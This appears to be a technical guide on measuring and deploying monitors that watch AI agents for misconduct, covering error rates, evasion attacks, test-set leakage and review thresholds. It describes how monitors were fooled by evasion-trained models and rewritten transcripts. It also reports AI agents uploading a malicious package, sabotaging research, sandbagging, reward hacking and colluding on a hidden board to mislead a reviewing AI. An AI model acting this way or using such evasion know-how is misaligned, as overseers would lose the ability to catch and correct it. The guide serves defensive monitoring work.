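| Existing prompt, developed against a different monitor | 0.5% | 0–1.9% |
| Prompt revised over two rounds | 6.4% | 2.6–11.1% |
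| Model trained to evade monitors | 20.8% | 12.5–29.6% |
| Existing attack transcripts rewritten repeatedly | 23.0% | 10.8–36.8% |

If 100 attacks occur each day, an FNR of 0.2% means one missed attack every five days, and 23% means 23 a day. A team that used only the two existing prompts could have concluded that the monitor was excellent. Griffin and colleagues had little success for several weeks before they found three ways past it. They developed all the attacks against substitute monitors, so someone who could practise on the real monitor might do better.

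Miss rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one harmful task, the monitor missed 74% of the rewritten transcripts but caught every attack by the specially trained model. On another, it missed a third of the trained model's attacks and none of the rewritten ones. In a second environment, built around software development, it missed under 1% of prompted and trained attacks but 16% of rewritten transcripts. That comparison is not quite fair, because only the rewriting method was tuned on material from the second environment.

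The monitor's FNR in deployment could lie anywhere in this range or outside it. Attacks made by prompting often contain giveaways, which make the FNR look too low. For example, the agent may mention a "side task" that appears nowhere in its visible instructions, and the monitor may quote that phrase when it flags the transcript. Prompting can also make the FNR look too high, because in some cases the monitor decided that an agent pursuing an unexplained task had hallucinated an instruction, and excused the behaviour as an honest mistake.

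Real incidents can have features that no test included. Griffin and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a security exercise. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic later tested a monitor on the incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. Griffin and colleagues know of no published attack method that had produced this kind of reasoning.

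Griffin and colleagues therefore ask evaluators for a "legitimacy argument", an explicit case for why results on artificial attacks are informative about real ones. Evaluators usually argue that their attacks are harsher than anything the monitor will face. But they can still dismiss a poor result by calling the attacks unrealistic, and to rely on a good result they have to show that the attacks really were harsh. Griffin and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

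The 23% may be too high, because nobody re-ran the rewritten actions and a language model judged whether they would still have worked. It may also be too low, because the monitored model was weaker than the monitor, whereas most leading companies' agents are at least as capable as the monitors that watch them. Even so, it shows that the monitor can fail often against attacks it has not seen, which the 0.2% failure rate on crude attacks does not reveal.

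### Make staged sessions look real

Capable models can often tell a test from real work, which can distort an evaluation. The monitored model may behave well because it has noticed the test, and the monitor may flag a transcript because it looks staged.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studies the first danger, but its method is useful for both. Petri, an automated auditing tool, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer system while another model does the work. Kissane and colleagues gave a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would mistake the audit for real use 50% of the time.

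Fifty audits designed to tempt a programming agent into cheating passed as real only 4.6% of the time. The figure rose to 32.8% when Petri could use system prompts, tool definitions and code from deployed products. Most operators already have such material, so this is an easy improvement to make. The exact figures depend on the comparison set, 25 of one researcher's own Claude Code sessions.

Realistic materials did little to make an implausible scenario convincing. In a scenario where the agent learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, audits passed as real almost 0% of the time even with genuine materials. Rewriting the scenario raised this to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

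Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real harmful conversations for tests. An evaluator who kept only the attacks that a judge found realistic would therefore discard some that closely resemble real attacks. It is better to compare artificial attacks with real ones, where any exist, and artificial benign sessions with ordinary traffic.

### Include the benign cases that look malicious

Random traffic alone is a poor test for false alarms because it contains few of the cases most likely to cause them. Google's test set for the Gemini monitors includes a separate group of harmless security questions, which Kramár and colleagues call "hard negatives". Security experts selected and labelled them. One asks how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax data breach exploited a software flaw. Others come from programmers who want their code checked for vulnerabilities or from students on security courses.

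Let h be the share of benign traffic that consists of hard cases. The overall FPR is then a weighted average:

FPR = (1 − h) × FPR on ordinary cases + h × FPR on hard cases

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose FPRs were 0.3% on ordinary short prompts and 14.1% on hard ones, this gives:

| Hard cases as a share of benign traffic | Overall FPR | Share of false alarms from hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
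| 1% | 0.44% | 32% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 84% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 98% |

For a service with many security customers, a test set without hard benign cases would understate false alarms more than fivefold. If half the benign cases were hard, the test set would overstate false alarms for most services by a similar or larger factor. Evaluators should therefore measure the FPR separately on hard and ordinary benign cases, then weight each by its share of the service's own traffic.

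Some hard cases have to come from that traffic, because people who invent them will think of the Equifax question but are less likely to think of a customer whose company named its backup script "ransom", or an agent that deletes thousands of files because a user asked it to clear a test folder. An earlier monitor's false alarms are a good source, but they include only the benign cases that confused that monitor.

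### Test the lengths and formats that occur in use

Kramár and colleagues also tested their monitors on very long prompts, which they made by surrounding short requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They padded malicious and harmless requests in a similar way, so the monitors could not tell them apart by length.

| Monitor | FNR, short attacks | FNR, long attacks | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long ordinary prompts |
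|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Maximum-score probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

(An attention probe learns which parts of the text to weight most heavily. The maximum-score probe in the last row has 20 sets of learned weights and adds up the highest score that each one gives to any token.)

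These five monitors perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, the attention probe misses seven in eight attacks, while the maximum-score probe catches every attack but also flags four-fifths of the harmless prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed its problem but made training 22 times as expensive. A probe that scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score was a cheaper solution. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts.

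The number of turns matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 19.7% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 14.1% of the single questions. An agent's transcript differs even more from a short prompt, because it may contain hundreds of tool calls and long stretches of program output, with the harmful step in the middle.

### What a balanced benchmark can show

Public benchmarks are a convenient substitute for building your own test set. AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, tests 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of which show misbehaviour. It covers safety violations (such as insecure code), answers distorted by a user's opinion or another misleading cue, and "specification gaming", which is close to what METR calls reward hacking.

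Each sample of misbehaviour is paired with a benign response to the same task. For the distorted answers, for example, Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which a model answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after they added a misleading cue. This pairing prevents a monitor from scoring well just by recognising suspicious topics.

As the earlier examples showed, precision measured on an even split of malicious and benign cases does not carry over to deployment, but the FNR and FPR can if the samples of each class are representative.

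AutoMonitor-Bench's samples probably don't represent the traffic of any particular service. Many of the benign samples answer requests that the researchers chose or altered to provoke misbehaviour, so they are closer to hard cases than to random traffic. For specification gaming, the researchers kept a case only if two experts agreed on the label, which excluded ambiguous cases. The 1,505 benign samples are also too few to demonstrate an FPR below about 0.2%.

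The benchmark is more useful for comparing monitors and finding their weak points. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for a flag, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms on the benign partners. The requirement helped little with distorted answers, which often have no single incriminating passage.

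Yang and colleagues also showed that training a monitor to detect one kind of misconduct can make it worse at detecting another. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect insecure code, its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to 0%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. Testing the trained monitor only on insecure code would not have revealed that increase.

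An average over a larger collection can hide such failures. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) puts eleven public reward-hacking datasets into one format and tests six models as monitors on six of the datasets. The best overall AUROC was 0.962. But on the two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, one of which is MALT, four of the strongest monitors had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the rest. The datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling, so the cause is unclear. Those two datasets are still the more relevant ones for an operator whose agents use tools.

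### Assemble and document the test set

1. Describe the deployment before collecting anything: what counts as one case, which model and tools the monitor will watch, what it will see, how long the inputs are, and what counts as misconduct.

2. Draw a random sample of real traffic for the ordinary benign set. Keep the awkward cases. Have people check a random part of the sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, and check every case that the monitor flags.

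3. Collect hard benign cases from the same traffic and keep them as a separate group. Estimate what share of traffic they represent.

4. Gather real misconduct and record how someone found each case. Set aside anything that the monitor under test discovered, since it is bound to do well on those cases.

5. Produce artificial attacks by several methods and with increasing effort. Use genuine prompts, tools and program code. Run each attack to confirm that it does the intended harm, and keep the early, crude attacks so that readers can see how the FNR changes with effort.

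6. Create benign sessions in the same artificial environments. Apply any editing to both classes, as METR did. Use these sessions to check whether the monitor reacts to the environment, and use real traffic to estimate the FPR.

7. Look for giveaways. Try to separate the classes with a keyword search, then with length alone. Read the monitor's explanations for its correct flags, and replace any attacks that it caught because of a phrase the evaluators put there.

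8. Divide the cases into a set for development and a set for the final test. Quan and colleagues found that several datasets use the same prompt for both a malicious and a benign response, so a random split can put one prompt on both sides. Keep all versions of a prompt, and all edits of a transcript, on the same side. Where possible, take the final test cases from a different source, as Kramár and colleagues did when they trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another.

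9. Report the FNR for each type of misconduct and each method of attack, and the FPR for each group of benign cases. Give the number of cases and a confidence interval every time.

Each transcript needs a record that stays with it, because a later user cannot reconstruct most of this information from the text:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Artificial attack, cloud-configuration environment |
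| Model and date | Model version and the day of the run |
| On-policy or off-policy | Off-policy: evaluators replaced the instructions afterwards |
| Changes to the text | A second model removed references to the instructions |
| Label and labeller | Malicious; two reviewers agreed |
| Evidence of harm | A script confirmed that the security control was off |
| Format | 140 tool calls, reasoning included |
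| Group | Final test set, second round of prompt revision |

The test set as a whole needs a short written argument for why its attacks are informative about the ones the operator fears. An operator worried about careless agents can cite real accidents in the set. An operator worried about a model that deliberately evades monitoring has no real cases to cite, so they should state how much effort went into the artificial attacks and which methods nobody tried.

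## Keep later knowledge out of the test

A monitor may do better on last year's attacks than on next year's because its training data may include reports of last year's attacks, and whoever wrote its prompt may have read them. A test that doesn't account for this advantage has temporal leakage. Malware researchers have measured how badly this leakage can distort results.

### Malware detectors tested in date order

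Malicious programs come in families that share code, so a detector trained on one member of a family can often detect the others. Researchers commonly test detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all their samples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Shuffling puts members of nearly every family in both the training and test data. In use, a detector also has to detect families that appeared after it was trained.

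Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training sample is older than every test sample.
2. Within each test period, the benign and malicious samples come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data is close to the share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They applied these conditions to two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The table gives F1 scores, with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

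| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Detecting malware older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Most of the errors in the realistic test were misses. Over the two years, MaMaDroid's precision averaged 0.77 and its recall only 0.20.

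Taking benign and malicious apps from different periods raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.65. If the malicious apps are older, for example, a detector can pick out the benign ones by their use of newer Android functions. But the same mistake lowered Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30 in an extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which used 259,230 apps from five years. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the mistake afterwards by subtracting a standard amount.

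An unrealistic share of malware can hide the decline. When malware made up 90% of the training and test data, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.96 even when the training apps were older than the test apps. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95. Evaluators of language-model monitors can meet the third condition by using the precision formula, so they don't need a test set that is 99.99% benign.

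These mistakes also change which detector looks best. Pendlebury and colleagues compared three detectors. MaMaDroid had the best score in the original papers, but it came last in the realistic test, where a neural network came first with a score of 0.64.

Android malware may be an extreme case. Kan and colleagues found that performance declined much less for detectors of malicious Windows programs and PDF files, though their PDF test covered only ten weeks. An estimate of how much a language-model monitor's performance declines has to come from that monitor's own results over time, not from the Android figures.

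### An average over time can hide the latest month

Pendlebury and colleagues sum up a detector's results over time in one number, the area under time (AUT). An evaluator takes a measure f, such as F1 or recall, and calculates it separately for each of N periods, usually months. AUT is the area under the line that joins these N points, divided by N − 1 so that a perfect detector scores 1:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

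Suppose a monitor's recall in four successive months is 0.96, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.82. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.95, 0.91 and 0.85, so

AUT = (0.95 + 0.91 + 0.85)/3 ≈ 0.90

The monitor misses 4% of attacks in the first month and 18% in the last, nearly twice the 10% that a reader might infer from an AUT of 0.90. A monitor whose recall rose from 0.82 to 0.96 over the same four months would have the same AUT. The formula also gives the last month half the weight of a middle month, although the last month is usually the best guide to the next one.

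For example, Kan and colleagues calculated an AUT of 0.50 for Drebin's F1 over four years, but it was 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three. It was still 0.55 in the quarter before that, so the final drop was sudden. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over the same period, but anyone deciding whether to keep relying on a monitor needs the monthly figures.

### How later knowledge gets into a language-model monitor

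Leakage is common in research on language models. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that in 47 of them (65%, though the paper elsewhere gives 57%), a model had certainly or probably trained on test data or on other information it would not have in practice. For 27 of the 47, they had no direct proof and relied on signs such as test data that was public before the model's training ended. Arp and colleagues had found data snooping, a broader fault, in a similar share of older security papers.

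Public attack collections are an obvious source of leakage. *Gate AI* (2026) warns that the best-known prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any detector built on a modern language model. To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test data to a small model's training data, which raised its F1 on three datasets of vulnerable code by 0.08 to 0.11.

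Accidental leaks can matter less. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a guard model had trained on part of its own test data. The model caught 99.6% of the attacks in one contaminated category, but removing that category from the test lowered overall recall only from 0.806 to 0.784. Part of that drop may have come from losing an easy category.

Leakage might also explain a much larger gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models. But many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may have been harder.

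The people who build a monitor can also leak later knowledge into its test. Evertz and colleagues' count excludes this kind of leak because it covers only training data. Suppose an agent leaks a password in June by writing it into a web address. In July, the team adds a sentence about passwords in web addresses to the monitor's prompt, then tests the new prompt on all incidents from January to June. The monitor will probably catch the June incident, but it did not have that sentence in June. Choosing among ten prompts by their scores on those incidents has a similar effect, even if none of the prompts mentions any of the incidents.

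Evaluators let later knowledge into the test when they choose a threshold after seeing the results. *GuardNet* (2026) ranks detectors on 200 prompts by the highest F1 each could reach at any threshold, but no operator could have picked that threshold in advance. METR reported recall at a fixed FPR, which is a milder case because the evaluator sets the threshold using the test's own benign runs. This is reasonable for comparing monitors. In use, however, a threshold that gave an FPR of 0.1% in April may give 0.3% in May, and an evaluator who resets the threshold to give 0.1% on each month's results won't notice that the reviewers' workload tripled.

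Later knowledge can also get into the test when the benign and malicious transcripts come from different versions of the monitored model, which breaks the second of the malware researchers' conditions. If all the malicious transcripts come from a 2025 model and the benign ones from current traffic, a monitor may learn to recognise the older model's phrasing. Classifiers can easily exploit such differences, as Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He trained probes on 18 collections of prompts, some entirely malicious and others entirely benign. In ordinary cross-validation, a probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When he tested each collection with a probe trained only on the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Another classifier correctly identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

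Finally, the provider may change the model behind a fixed name. If a team repeats January's test in June, the new model may have trained on reports of the January attacks. Evertz and colleagues found that 74% of the papers they reviewed gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and none discussed the problem. When they tested GPT-4 at detecting hateful posts, the June 2023 version had a recall of 82% and a version from January 2024 had 41%, though a paper could have called either one just "GPT-4".

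Such changes can also happen without an announcement. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 publicly available model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each service a single letter and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens, because a lasting shift in these suggests that something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. Some may have involved only software or hardware, and the method doesn't show whether a change affects a monitor's verdicts.

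### "The model never trained on the labels"

A defender of prompted monitors might say that this applies only to trained classifiers, because a prompted model has no training set of labelled transcripts and, if the operator's own transcripts are private, cannot have memorised which ones are malicious. Evertz and colleagues found some support for this view even with public data. They took 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from a well-known dataset and gave seven language models the first half of each. When asked to supply the rest, the models did not reproduce any of them.

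But a model can benefit from later knowledge about a transcript even if the transcript wasn't in its training data. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in calendar invitations in March, and security blogs describe the trick in April. A model whose training data run to May has learned from those blogs that instructions in a calendar invitation are suspicious, which no model could have done in March.

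Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, analyse the same problem in tests where language models "forecast" events that have already happened. In their model, leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth. This leaves 1 − w of the original error, so the squared error, which they use to score forecasts, falls to (1 − w)² of its original value. A forecast that absorbs half of the available information (w = 0.5) therefore has 75% less squared error.

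Leaked knowledge can change a monitor's verdict even if the monitor remembers it only vaguely. Suppose that, without leakage, a monitor would give a malicious transcript a 40% probability of being malicious. If leakage moves that estimate halfway to certainty, it rises to 70%. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor then flags a transcript it would otherwise have missed.

It is uncertain how often this happens. At the dates they tested, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models whose scores looked suspicious, though they studied forecasting rather than monitoring. Private labels can't leak into the test if the model never saw them, but knowledge of the attack technique still can, and so can the prompt writer's knowledge of the incidents.

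Telling the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date is unreliable. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because language models can't reliably tell whether something they know dates from before or after the cutoff.

A popular check for leakage compares scores on cases from before and after the model's training data ends. Evertz and colleagues recommend it, but it can mislead in both directions. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. Four of the models still did better on the older of these questions, which would count as a sign of leakage under this check. Training gives models more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information goes out of date.

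Conversely, steady scores don't prove that nothing leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of similar papers, most models did worse on the later ones. Rewriting the papers as questions had apparently hidden the advantage of having seen them.

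If a monitor's score falls after the cutoff, the cause could be leakage, new kinds of attack, or both. An operator who only wants to know how the monitor will do next month does not need to separate them, because the later score is the better forecast either way.

### Knowing about past attacks is an advantage in use

The prompt of a working monitor should still cover every attack discovered so far, because attackers reuse techniques. A team should update the prompt after each incident and rerun old incidents to confirm that the monitor would now catch a repeat. But the team should not treat the resulting score as a forecast of how well the monitor will catch attacks that nobody has seen yet.

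If a share s of next month's attacks repeat known techniques, then

expected recall = s × recall on known techniques + (1 − s) × recall on new techniques

Suppose a monitor catches 98% of repeated attacks and 60% of attacks that use new techniques. If 70% of next month's attacks are repeats, its recall will be about 87%. If attackers learn that the old tricks no longer work and only 20% are repeats, its recall will be about 68%. A test on old incidents would give 98% in both cases.

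### A time-ordered test, step by step

1. **Record every cutoff date.** List the latest information that could have reached the monitor by each route. The test may use only events after the last of these dates. For example:

| Source of information | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The language model's training data | 31 January |
| Incidents that the prompt's writers had read | 20 March |
| Examples included in the prompt | 20 March |
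| Transcripts used to set the threshold | 30 April |

Here the test can begin on 1 May. Providers give only approximate dates for their training data, so a gap before the test is sensible when the model's own cutoff is the latest date. Zhang and Stadie left at least 30 days.

2. **Set the threshold on data from before the test.** Pendlebury and colleagues did something similar when they tuned the share of malware in their training data. They divided a year of training data into eight months for training and four later months for tuning, and left the test years alone. A monitor's team could write the prompt using incidents up to March, set the threshold on April's transcripts and test from May onwards.

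3. **Freeze the whole system.** Save the exact model version, the prompt, the threshold, the length at which inputs are cut off and the amount of reasoning allowed. Turn off web search, which could find reports of the attacks. Fixing the model alone is not enough. In March and April 2026, three product changes made Claude Code perform worse, one of them to its reasoning effort, although the underlying model stayed the same, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Rerunning a fixed set of transcripts every week will reveal some unintended changes. Chauvin and colleagues' method is more sensitive and costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks, but it requires a provider that reveals token probabilities.

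4. **Collect benign and malicious cases from the same months.** They should also come from the same versions of the monitored model. Record when each attack took place and when someone first described its technique, so that new techniques can have their own recall figure.

5. **Run the test once.** If the team studies the misses and improves the prompt, the events from those months become development data. The next test has to use later ones.

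6. **Report each month separately.** Give recall, FPR and the number of cases behind each. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 samples in each period, which in their data meant roughly 100 malicious ones. Few operators will see that many attacks in a month. With 50 attacks, a measured recall of 82% is compatible with a true value between about 69% and 90%, so a small operator may have to report by quarter.

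7. **Recalculate the recent months later.** Some missed attacks come to light only after a delay, and until then they count as benign or are missing from the data. Recall for the latest month therefore tends to look too high. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their data at the end of 2016 partly because virus scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle.

### When no known attack is recent enough

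An operator with a new model may have no malicious events from after the model's training cutoff. Benign traffic arrives every day, so the operator can still measure the FPR in date order. The report should give that figure and state that recall on later attacks is still unmeasured. There are several partial substitutes for measuring that recall.

One option is to test an older language model whose training data end before the known incidents, using a prompt written by someone who hasn't read about them. The resulting recall figure has little leakage, but it is for a different and probably weaker monitor. The current monitor may well do better, though one can't tell from its score on the same incidents how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from leakage.

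Evaluators can also have people invent attacks after the cutoff, as *Gate AI* proposes. The writers should not see the monitor's prompt. An attack written this week may only reword a trick from 2023, so evaluators should record which techniques the writers already knew.

When events are undated, an evaluator can fall back on Fomin's method of holding out each data source in turn. An evaluator can also hold out a whole technique, by removing every example of it from the prompt and from any training data the team controls, and then measure how often the monitor catches it. Both methods test whether a monitor can cope with something unfamiliar to its builders, but they don't remove what the underlying language model had already learned.

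The operator can replace these estimates with results from real attacks as they arrive, but a few attacks are weak evidence. If the monitor catches all of the first five, its true recall could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. After 30 catches in a row, that lower limit rises to about 90%.

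## Set the threshold, add stages and plan human review

A time-ordered test gives recall and an FPR for every threshold. To choose one, an operator also needs to know how bad each kind of error is, or how many flags people can read.

### Set the threshold from costs

Let C_miss be the cost of missing a malicious case and C_false the cost of a false alarm. With π as the base rate, the expected cost of errors per case is

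π × FNR × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false

The operator calculates this for each threshold and picks the lowest result. Splitting the cases by score shows what drives the answer. The invented ten-point monitor from earlier read 10,000 transcripts, ten of them malicious. Suppose each false alarm costs $15 of a reviewer's time:

| Score | Malicious | Benign | Cost of false alarms per attack found |
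|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 5 | 10 | $30 |
| 6–7 | 3 | 90 | $450 |
| 4–5 | 1 | 400 | $6,000 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 9,490 | $142,350 |

If a missed attack costs $1,000, the threshold should be 6, because reviewing the 4–5 band costs more than it saves. If a missed attack costs $10,000, the threshold should be 4. A threshold of 4 is too low at $1,000 an attack even though false alarms cost an average of only about $830 per attack found, because the last attack cost $6,000 to find.

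The operator doesn't need exact costs, since any figure between $450 and $6,000 leads to the same threshold. The base rate matters more, because if attacks are ten times rarer, every figure in the last column is ten times higher. A real operator would need far more than ten malicious cases, because a single attack determines the figure for the 4–5 band.

In this table, a transcript that scores 6 or 7 out of 10 has about a 3% chance of being malicious, so a score of 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance.

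When a miss could be catastrophic, the cost formula gives a threshold so low that nearly everything is flagged. The threshold then has to depend on how many flags reviewers can handle.

### Set the threshold from reviewers' capacity

In the million-session example, 20 reviewers can read 960 flags a day, so the monitor can flag 0.096% of sessions. The operator sorts a recent week's scores and sets the threshold so that only the top 0.096% exceed it. This method needs no labels, cost estimates or base rate, so it suits a newly launched monitor.

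AISI researchers have suggested calibrating monitors this way on live data, to a flag rate of 0.1%. For a trial before deployment, they used about 3,000 transcripts as a stand-in for live traffic, so only three flagged transcripts determined the threshold. Their monitor, a prompted Claude Sonnet 4, gave scores from 1 to 100, and moving the threshold by one point could change the flag rate considerably. At the 0.1% setting, recall ranged from 0% to 85% depending on the kind of misconduct, and was 7% on METR's examples of reward hacking.

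A fixed flag rate keeps the review workload manageable, but it limits recall when misconduct is more common than the flag rate. If 1% of sessions are malicious, a monitor that flags 0.1% of sessions can catch at most a tenth of the malicious ones.

Calculating the threshold from both the cost formula and review capacity is useful. If the formula calls for 5,000 flags a day and reviewers can read only 960, the operator can work out what more reviewers, or a better filter before human review, would be worth.

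### Blocking and queueing need different thresholds

Blocking an action can prevent all of the loss, while flagging it for later review can prevent only the loss that hasn't happened yet. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, and lower latency could eventually let it check actions before they happen. A review after 30 minutes may be soon enough to replace a leaked password, but too late to save a deleted database that had no backup.

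Suppose a malicious action would do $10,000 of damage, and a later review would prevent $3,000 of it. The earlier break-even rule, cost divided by loss prevented, then gives roughly these thresholds:

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Loss prevented | Flag if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, and the agent tries another way | $0.50 | $10,000 | 0.005% |
| Queue for human review | $15 | $3,000 | 0.5% |
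| Block, and an overnight job stops | $500 | $10,000 | about 5% |

Whether a monitor that blocks actions should flag more or less readily than one that queues them for review depends on what happens after a block. A false block does little harm if the agent can find another way to do the task, but it can waste a night's work if the agent stops and nobody is there to restart it.

A blocking monitor also has to judge each action before seeing what follows, so error rates measured on finished transcripts don't apply to it.

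An operator can block only irreversible actions and queue other suspicious sessions for review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a blocking monitor aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Later review is least useful for these actions. Unlike a silent flag, however, a block immediately shows a malicious user that an attempt has failed.

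### Add a second stage

If no single threshold gives acceptable recall with a manageable number of flags, the operator can add a stage. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything, and a slower, more accurate one checks only what the first flagged.

Suppose the first stage has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 5%. The second stage clears 95% of the false flags but also, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. In the million-session example, with 100 malicious sessions a day, this gives:

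| | Malicious | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by stage one | 95 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| Still flagged after stage two | 85.5 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

A case has to pass both stages to stay flagged, so the rates multiply. Recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the FPR is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of 20 but misses nine or ten attacks that the first stage caught. People would still need about 850 hours a day to read the remaining flags at ten minutes each, so this operator needs a stricter second stage or a third stage.

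Staging also saves compute. If the first monitor uses 1 unit of compute per session, the second uses 100, and the first passes 10% of sessions to the second, the two together average 11 units per session, compared with 100 for running the second monitor on every session.

Overall recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold. Its false alarms use only computing time, so its FPR can be higher than human reviewers could handle. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's monitoring tests with newer models. At an FPR of 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging. In the million-session example, that FPR means 50,000 false alarms a day, which is too many for people to read without a second monitor to filter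 them.

To set both thresholds, the operator can try a range of first-stage thresholds that the computing budget allows. For each one, the second threshold should be just high enough to keep the final flags within reviewers' capacity. The best pair has the highest recall on the development data.

### Stages that share a model or prompt repeat each other's mistakes

The multiplication above works only if the second stage's rates are measured on cases that the first stage flagged. A monitor that clears 95% of all benign traffic will usually clear a smaller share of another monitor's false alarms, because those cases are harder to classify.

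Suppose both stages have Gemini 2.5 Flash's FPRs from the earlier example, 0.3% on ordinary prompts and 14.1% on harmless security questions. If security questions make up 10% of benign traffic, each stage has an overall FPR of 1.7%. If the stages' errors were independent, both would flag only 0.03% of benign prompts. But a security question that triggers one stage is more likely than average to trigger the other, so even if errors are independent within each group of prompts, both stages flag 0.2%, seven times as many. If the second stage repeats the first with the same model and prompt, it flags nearly all the same benign prompts, and the combined FPR stays close to 1.7%.

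Misses can overlap in the same way. Two copies of a model lack the same knowledge, and two monitors with the same prompt have the same definition of misconduct. If the prompt doesn't mention a type of attack, both may miss it.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. People and language models read the records of research projects, some of which a researcher had sabotaged, and tried to identify each planted flaw. A human audit scored 21.9% on average, with half marks for partial answers. Taking the better of two people's answers for each flaw raised the average to 33.9%. If their misses had been independent, it would have been about 39%.

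Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 37.1%. Taking the better of its answers to two different prompts raised this to 45.5%, whereas it would have risen to about 60% if the misses were independent. The second prompt therefore gave only 36% of the improvement expected from independence, compared with around 70% for a second person. Half marks make these comparisons rough, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also gained less than half of the improvement expected from independence when given a second prompt.

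A second stage can also introduce errors by accepting misleading claims in the material it reviews. Semafor describes a case from METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One AI analyst raised a concern about an attacker. A second suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting together.

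Using a different model for the second stage should reduce the overlap. Giving the second stage different information, such as the full transcript when the first stage saw only the actions, might also reduce it. In either case, the operator should measure how the second stage performs on the first stage's flags, both true and false.

### A weaker trusted monitor or the strongest model

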